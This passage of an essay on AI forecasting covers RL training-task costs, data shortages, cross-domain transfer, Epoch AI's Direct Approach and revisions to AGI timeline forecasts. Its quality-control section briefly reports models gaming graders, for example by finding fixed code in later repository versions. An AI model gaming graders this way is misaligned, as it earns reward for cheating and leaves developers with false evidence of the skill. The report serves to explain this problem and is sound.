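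These runs were a million times smaller than GPT-4 scale, and the models in the table had far more parameters per unique token, between 1.4 and 4.4. GPT-4 reportedly had about 0.14 per training token, even counting all its experts. If the law holds at that size, a few passes through general web text would do a frontier model little harm. But a trillion-parameter model fine-tuned on a billion tokens of specialist text, such as maintenance records, would have a thousand parameters per token, so repetition would help least in the domains that have the least data. Mixing the specialist text into a much larger collection might reduce this effect.

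Developers can also have models write new text, as NVIDIA did for almost all of Nemotron-4's fine-tuning data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity (too little data of a kind the developer already has), quality (too few good demonstrations of a skill), and coverage (no data on some skills). Models can easily produce more text of a familiar kind. They can also improve quality by thinking about a problem for a long time and keeping the best solution for training.

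Coverage is harder because a model can't describe work it hasn't learned about. Forethought adds that synthetic data often teaches less than human data, and that models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models trained on a mix that includes human text. Today's models learned about their own architecture from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it in different ways, and a handful of papers on a new technique would not teach them as well. SPADE's self-made games had a similar weakness. When the model wrote them without first reading human documents, they were nearly all alike.

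### What the tasks would cost

RL tasks have no ready source comparable to the web for text, so labs mostly have to buy or build them. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard in their interviews were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. An environment shared by many tasks costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack costs around $300,000.

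These prices make it possible to cost the task-time figures derived from Barnett and colleagues' estimate, which were 200 years for RL at GPT-4 scale and 6,000 years for RL at 6e26 FLOP. Both count years of nonstop work. Split into eight-hour tasks, 200 years comes to:

200 × 365 × 24 / 8 ≈ 220,000 tasks

| | GPT-4 scale | 6e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Task-time | 200 years | 6,000 years |
| Eight-hour tasks | 220,000 | 6.6 million |
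| Cost at $200 each | $44 million | $1.3 billion |
| Cost at $2,000 each | $440 million | $13 billion |
| Compute at $2 per H100-hour | $28 million | $830 million |

The table assumes that:

- **Eight-hour tasks sell at the usual prices.** The low price works out at only $25 per hour of task-time, and the seller also has to write a grader, so the upper half of the range is more likely.
- **The lab doesn't pay for exclusive use.** Two founders of companies that build environments said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much.
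- **Environments are included.** If they are extra and each supports 200 tasks, the GPT-4-scale run needs 1,100 of them, for another $22 million to $330 million.
- **The lab buys every task new.** It neither reuses tasks from earlier models nor generates them automatically.

Labs already break the last assumption. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites and that labs reuse such copies for later models. Tasks stop being useful sooner than the copies do. One of Barber and Denain's contacts said that a lab might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so a better model needs harder tasks even in a reused environment.

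Developers can also generate software tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories. It kept the ones that fixed a described problem and came with tests, had a language model write the installation steps, and ran the tests before and after each fix. That left 21,336 usable tasks, or about 5%. Another method adds bugs to working programs and keeps those that make a test fail. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, about a ninth of the number in the table, though many probably take a person much less than eight hours.

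Automatic generation could make programming tasks very cheap to produce. It helps much less in law, medicine or accounting, where few records come with a ready-made test and labs pay professionals to write the tasks and grading rules. A lab that wants variety would therefore pay most for the tasks least like programming.

Even the higher GPT-4-scale figure is small compared with what labs spend on compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The tasks for a GPT-4-scale run would cost at most about 1% of that annual amount, and those for the larger run between 3% and a third. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Even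 that would be far less than any leading lab spends on compute.

The comparison also casts doubt on the number of tasks in the table, where the tasks cost more than the compute used to train on them. Labs spend more on compute than on tasks. Mechanize estimates that they use about $2,400 of compute on each task, whereas the table implies about $130. At $2,400 per task, $28 million of compute would be enough for only about 12,000 tasks, which would cost $2 million to $24 million. A lab that pays $2,000 for a task has good reason to let the model attempt it many times, which uses more compute without requiring more tasks. So the table probably overstates how many tasks a lab would buy for a run of a given size. But 12,000 tasks offer less variety than 220,000, however often the model attempts them, and Barnett and colleagues think variety produces transfer.

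### Quality control

Quality control may limit the supply of training tasks more than money does. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck". Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure they aren't having a language model write the tasks. Another founder said their company could earn more if it could produce tasks of the required quality faster.

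The most common defect is a grader that a model can fool. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the answer online or find the repaired code in a later version of the repository. The grader then gives full marks, and training reinforces the cheating instead of the skill. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to remove such loopholes. A lab researcher also complained about carelessly generated copies of websites that had too many bugs to be useful for training. Each task uses $2,400 of compute, so a bad one can waste more money than it cost to buy.

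Making the tasks would also take a lot of labor. If one person needs a week to build and check an eight-hour task, 220,000 tasks would take about 4,400 working years and 6.6 million about 130,000. The smaller set is a big project for a few large contractors, while the larger would need more than 40,000 people for three years, all writing tasks that are too hard for the current model and free of loopholes.

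The tasks that are easiest to produce may also be the least useful for transfer. Mathematics problems need no environment and a program can check their answers, but one founder said that they transfer less well to other abilities. This evidence is anecdotal and the founder sells alternatives to mathematics problems, but it fits Hu and colleagues' finding that RL on mathematics did not improve performance in law, medicine or finance.

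### Whether scarce data will stall progress

The argument for a long stall concerns projects that take months. The web has many finished papers and programs but very few full records of how people made them, including the abandoned drafts, failed experiments and feedback. A model trained on the finished work may not learn how to carry out a long project. It can't generate the missing records because it can't yet do the work. Reinforcement learning on month-long tasks is also slow and yields few scores. If short tasks don't teach the necessary skills, labs will have to record people at work, project by project, which could take years or decades.

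Forethought accepts much of this for current methods. It says a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because code is abundant but examples of good research judgment are not. The length of the delay would depend on how well RL generalizes. If it generalizes badly, labs may need to record researchers' screens or build RL environments for most parts of their work.

But Forethought expects labs to automate AI research first, rather than collect millions of examples of every job. AI would then find learning algorithms that need as little data as people do. A learning algorithm can work in almost any domain, even though the networks it trains generalize poorly. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Cotra's savannah example also supports this point, because the way people learn has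 carried over from hunting to string theory.

With an algorithm like that, collecting the data could be quick. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one job could record over 300 working years of experience in four months. That equals about 76 years of nonstop work, more than a third of the task-time needed for RL at GPT-4 scale. The recordings would still lack graders, and companies might refuse to share them with an AI developer that could sell the result to their competitors. Forethought thinks exclusive deals would persuade many companies to share.

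Forethought also expects training material to run short while AI is improving itself. There would be no human writing about techniques AI had just invented, and no human experts for it to copy once it had surpassed them. Forethought expects these shortages to slow each step by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if they more than doubled the total time.

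The weakest part of this reply is the claim that learning efficiency will improve. Forethought extrapolates from past gains in software, but says it is unclear how much less data language models need now than they used to, and that much of the measured gain may have come from better data. If so, the trend is evidence that labs have been good at finding data, but it is little help in predicting how they would manage without it. The comparison with people proves that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not that AI researchers, human or artificial, will find one soon.

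The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what happens after AI research is automated. Both expect labs to need a lot of specialized data before then if RL transfers poorly, and experiments so far show little transfer to distant domains. Labs are best placed to collect such data in AI research, where they employ the experts, own the code and can watch their models fail at real work, so a long stall is less likely there than in fields where others own the records.

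## How uncertain the estimates are

Estimates of the compute needed for transfer differ by factors of millions. Forecasters may start from wrong inputs. For example, DeepSeek's own figures later contradicted what forecasters had assumed about DeepSeek-R1's compute and number of problems. Forecasters may also extrapolate a transfer law far beyond the experiments behind it, and most of these laws come from runs thousands of times smaller than GPT-4's. Or they may misunderstand what transfer requires.

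Better data reduces input errors and larger experiments reduce extrapolation errors, but a formula with the wrong form is harder to detect. A confidence interval shows which values of the formula's constants fit the data, assuming the form is right. For example, more experiments could estimate K and α in Cotra's formula more precisely, which would narrow the range of compute. But the formula would still assume that a model needs as many data points for a 12-day task as for a one-second task. If that is wrong, the true figure could be up to a million times lower, far outside the interval.

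Forecasters can allow for flaws in their model by guessing how likely it is to be wrong. In *AI Timelines*, Erdil gave even odds that compute-based forecasting had missed something important. This raised his median estimate for automating remote jobs to 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. He described these as betting odds based on intuition.

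### How many tasks a GPT-4-scale run would use

Inputs alone can change an estimate enormously. Mechanize's original estimate for R1, from June 2025, implies about 1e18 FLOP per problem, or 20 million problems for a GPT-4-scale run. Two months later, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that labs would soon spend $2,400 of compute on each task. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, a dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP:

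2,400 × 7e17 ≈ 1.7e21 FLOP per task

2e25 / 1.7e21 ≈ 12,000 tasks

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1,700. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts at a task of 500,000 tokens each cost $480. Erdil and colleagues assumed that a lab would use each task five times, which brings the total to $2,400. The table compares these inputs with those behind the original R1 estimate.

| | R1 estimate | $2,400 estimate | Effect on compute per task |
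|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 4,000 | 500,000 | 125 times more |
| Attempts per problem in one run | 870 | 64 | 14 times fewer |
| Runs that use the task | 1 | 5 | 5 times more |
| FLOP per token | 3e11 | 1e13 | 35 times more |

Together these make a factor of about 1,600, and rounding accounts for the rest.

Software tasks do require longer attempts than the mathematics problems R1 practiced, because a model has to read files, run commands and fix its mistakes. R1 could answer its problems in a few thousand tokens. Erdil and colleagues put the average attempt at about 20,000 tokens on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 100,000 on the newest RL tasks. They reached 500,000 by assuming another year of fivefold growth. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the same run would use five times as many tasks.

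The figure of 870 attempts per problem for R1 rests on Erdil's guesses about its training. DeepSeek's published figures imply about 26, so the true gap between the two kinds of task is probably wider than 1,700. The five uses also include research runs and later models, but GPT-4 scale refers to only one final run. Counting a single run makes the cost $480 per task and raises the number of tasks from 12,000 to 60,000.

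The $15 price is also a poor guide to FLOP, because it includes any profit margin and because chips often run well below 40% of peak speed when generating text. It is what xAI charged customers for text from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues used it because a lab that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell that text, so the price is a sensible measure of cost. With R1's FLOP per token, 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens would take 9.5e18 FLOP, and a GPT-4-scale run would use about 2 million tasks.

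The gap is much smaller when measured by how long the tasks would take a person. If each of the 12,000 tasks takes eight hours, they add up to 11 years of nonstop work, compared with 190 years for 20 million five-minute problems.

All of these figures show how many tasks a given amount of compute would use up, not how many different tasks a model needs before its skills transfer. A lab could use its whole compute budget on 12,000 tasks and find that it needed 12 million, or that 1,000 would have worked just as well.

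### From loss to an upper bound

Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to avoid counting tasks by starting from a model's loss. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human. The reverse isn't true, since a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. The compute needed to imitate an expert is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match one.

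The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the loss above the floor, A/N^α + B/D^β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If the floor is the unpredictability of human text itself, the rest measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, about whether a person or the model wrote the text.
2. Add up the evidence. A perfect judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence on average. (The natural logarithm of 9-to-1 odds is 2.2, and the judge ends up on the wrong side one time in ten.)
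3. Multiply by a slowdown factor, S, because human judges miss most of the evidence:

   tokens needed to detect the model ≈ 1.76 × S / (loss above the floor)

4. Choose how many tokens the model must write without detection, and work back to the loss and then to the compute.

With Epoch AI's central constants, a model trained efficiently at GPT-4 scale has a loss about 0.12 above the floor. A perfect judge would detect the model after 14 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that a human expert would need 53 times as many (S = 53), or about 760.

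Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens. To get through a whole paper undetected, the model would need a loss about 7 times closer to the floor. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law, that takes 440,000 times as much compute. The answer depends heavily on S:

| Slowdown factor | Tokens to detect a GPT-4-scale model | Compute to write 5,600 tokens undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (15th percentile) | 140 | 5e35 FLOP |
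| 53 (median) | 760 | 9e30 FLOP |
| 290 (85th percentile) | 4,100 | 1e26 FLOP |

The middle figure is close to Cotra's median for short horizons, 1e31 FLOP, but the agreement means little because a guess about human judges can change the result by more than nine orders of magnitude. Loss falls so slowly with compute that making the required text ten times longer, or the judge ten times sharper, multiplies the compute needed by about 3 million. The middle figure also extrapolates the scaling law to about 15 million times the compute of the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

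Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure S. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The experiment would be cheap compared with a large training run and could remove more uncertainty.

### How Epoch AI builds the distribution

Epoch AI turns the formula into a probability distribution by simulation. Each trial draws values for the slowdown factor, the required length of text and the constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' law, then calculates the compute. Epoch AI polled its own staff about the slowdown factor and the required length. It gives an 80% chance that the length is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens.

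Epoch AI then adjusts the result twice. In some trials, a model from 2023 or earlier should already have been transformative, so the first adjustment lowers the probability of those compute levels and of levels just above them. The second moves the whole distribution closer to 1e25 FLOP, because the method gives an upper bound and the true requirement is probably lower. It multiplies each value's distance from 1e25, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so 1e32 FLOP becomes 1e30. The ratio is a judgment based on the view that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

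Epoch AI combined this with trends in spending, chips and algorithms to get a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. It warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view.

The simulation's "domain transfer multiplier" converts Epoch AI's estimate of how fast algorithms were improving in computer vision into a rate for models that might become transformative. Its median is about 0.66, so the simulation typically assumes progress about two-thirds as fast as in vision. Despite its name, the multiplier doesn't measure how much of a model's skill carries over to a new domain, and the simulation has no input that does.

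### Why lower loss doesn't guarantee transfer

Loss is an average over all the text, so it can hide large differences in how well models predict text in a specialty. If one token in a thousand is about tax law and a model's loss on those tokens falls by 1, a huge improvement, its average loss falls by only 0.001. At GPT-4 scale, about 5% more compute would lower the average by the same amount without necessarily teaching the model any tax law.

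Loss also gives every token equal weight. A scientific paper can read well but contain one wrong step that ruins the experiment, and the judge in the Direct Approach may not notice it. Conversely, RL can improve a skill without further training on text prediction, as it did for mathematics in R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without supervised fine-tuning.

Most importantly for transfer, a model's loss on web text can keep falling while its loss in another domain stays high. Epoch AI acknowledges that Hoffmann and colleagues' law comes from internet data rather than scientific work. Barnett's later experiments, in which the fitted transfer gap ranged from 0.17 to 2.57, show how much this could matter. Even for mathematics papers, which had the smallest gap, unlimited pre-training would have left the loss about 0.11 above the floor. With S at 53:

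1.76 × 53 / 0.11 ≈ 850 tokens

If one missing term is added, a judge would detect the model after about 850 tokens however much general text it had trained on. The pre-training needed to write a 5,600-token paper undetected would then be infinite rather than just very large. A larger model or more fine-tuning data might close the gap. Epoch AI's distribution spans dozens of orders of magnitude but leaves out the possibility that no amount of pre-training is enough.

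### How the 2023 forecasts have fared

The forecasts in *AI Timelines* can be used to compare views about transfer with events. The median dates for automating 99% of remote jobs are late 2027 for Kokotajlo, 2036 for Cotra and 2063 for Erdil, so none has passed. Erdil also described what he expected to see before then.

| Erdil's expectation in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within 5 years | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
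| Single labs might earn about $30 billion a year within 10 years | OpenAI passed that rate by late 2026 |
| Training runs reach 1e28 to 1e30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years | If growth since Grok 4 has stayed on trend, the largest run will reach 1e28 around mid-2027 |
| AI can't replace people at most tasks even after such runs | Still open |

Skill and revenue arrived much earlier than he expected, while compute is only somewhat ahead of his forecast. He expected models to win Olympiad gold when training runs reached about 1e28 FLOP, but the largest run with a known size was about 5e26 FLOP when they did, so mathematical skill took less compute than he expected. This is weak evidence about transfer, because labs trained directly on mathematics. His doubts about models replacing people have held up better, since the best models met only 65% of the criteria when Hong and colleagues tested them on Epoch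 AI's own work.

The arrival of AGI wouldn't settle who was right about transfer. In 2023, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of "AGI by 2027", Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. AGI arriving by then would favor Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by about 8 to 1, and its absence would favor Erdil's by about 2 to 1. But Kokotajlo could be right about the date even if he was wrong about transfer, because he thought specialist models would be enough to speed up AI research.

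### How the forecasters changed their minds

All three revised their views. Cotra had funded benchmarks with tasks that take experts from 15 minutes to a few hours, and she expected models to master them in two to three years. In early 2025, models were on course to do it in 12 to 18 months, and she shortened her timelines a lot. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use, but none had appeared.

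Weak transfer between domains would look like fast progress in programming and slow progress on errands. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that a senior employee at an AI company had thought reasoning skills might spread from domains with checkable answers to those without. He lengthened his timeline when reasoning models improved at mathematics and code but not at booking a flight or organizing an event. The article adds that many people thought newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, were changing this.

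Cotra's later forecasts were too optimistic in some areas and too pessimistic in others. She reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering soon looked "much too conservative".

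Erdil's median has moved steadily earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved later and then back again.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs | about 2063 |
| Erdil | early 2025 | Remote jobs | about 2055 |
| Erdil | cited in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
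| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | cited in March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 2030 |

The rows are hard to compare because their milestones differ. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median wait forecast by someone who expects it within a few years. By November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

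### The November 2026 update

Kokotajlo's latest change shows how events can differ from a detailed model's forecasts. The forecasting model at the AI Futures Project, where he works, simulates how AI speeds up AI research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method, which extrapolates the length of coding tasks that models can complete, had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know how long a task a model would have to complete to count as a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length would be enough. They began using other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

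In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

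All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations support these estimates, giving dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues made another estimate by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which moved the median to February 2027. This method works well if the model is sound and its inputs were wrong. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining futures may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to what comes next. The team looked for the cause of the surprise but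 reached no firm conclusion.

METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The November estimate, however, puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of that scenario.

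The update is also weak evidence about transfer. AI labs have more data on AI research than on almost any other work, so a model could take over that research without learning much that carries over to law or medicine. The forecast for all white-collar work holds only if skills transfer more broadly, or if the models doing AI research quickly find a way to do without that transfer.

### The case for wide distributions

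In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord argues that forecasters should accept this uncertainty instead of picking a side, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. Many of them are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

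He suggests that averaging the three distributions from the 2023 dialogue is a reasonable approach. The forecasters gave probabilities of 50%, 20% and 6% for AGI by 2027, which average about 25%. Averaging protects against trusting the wrong forecaster, but not against a mistake that all three share. Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from compute-based models, and Erdil gave such models half the weight in his forecast, so the spread between their forecasts may understate the uncertainty.

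Ord's range was wide, but it gave only about a 10% chance of transformative AI by March 2029, far less than the AI Futures Project now gives a similar milestone. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), even Erdil now gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, though the two agreed that the difference was not huge.
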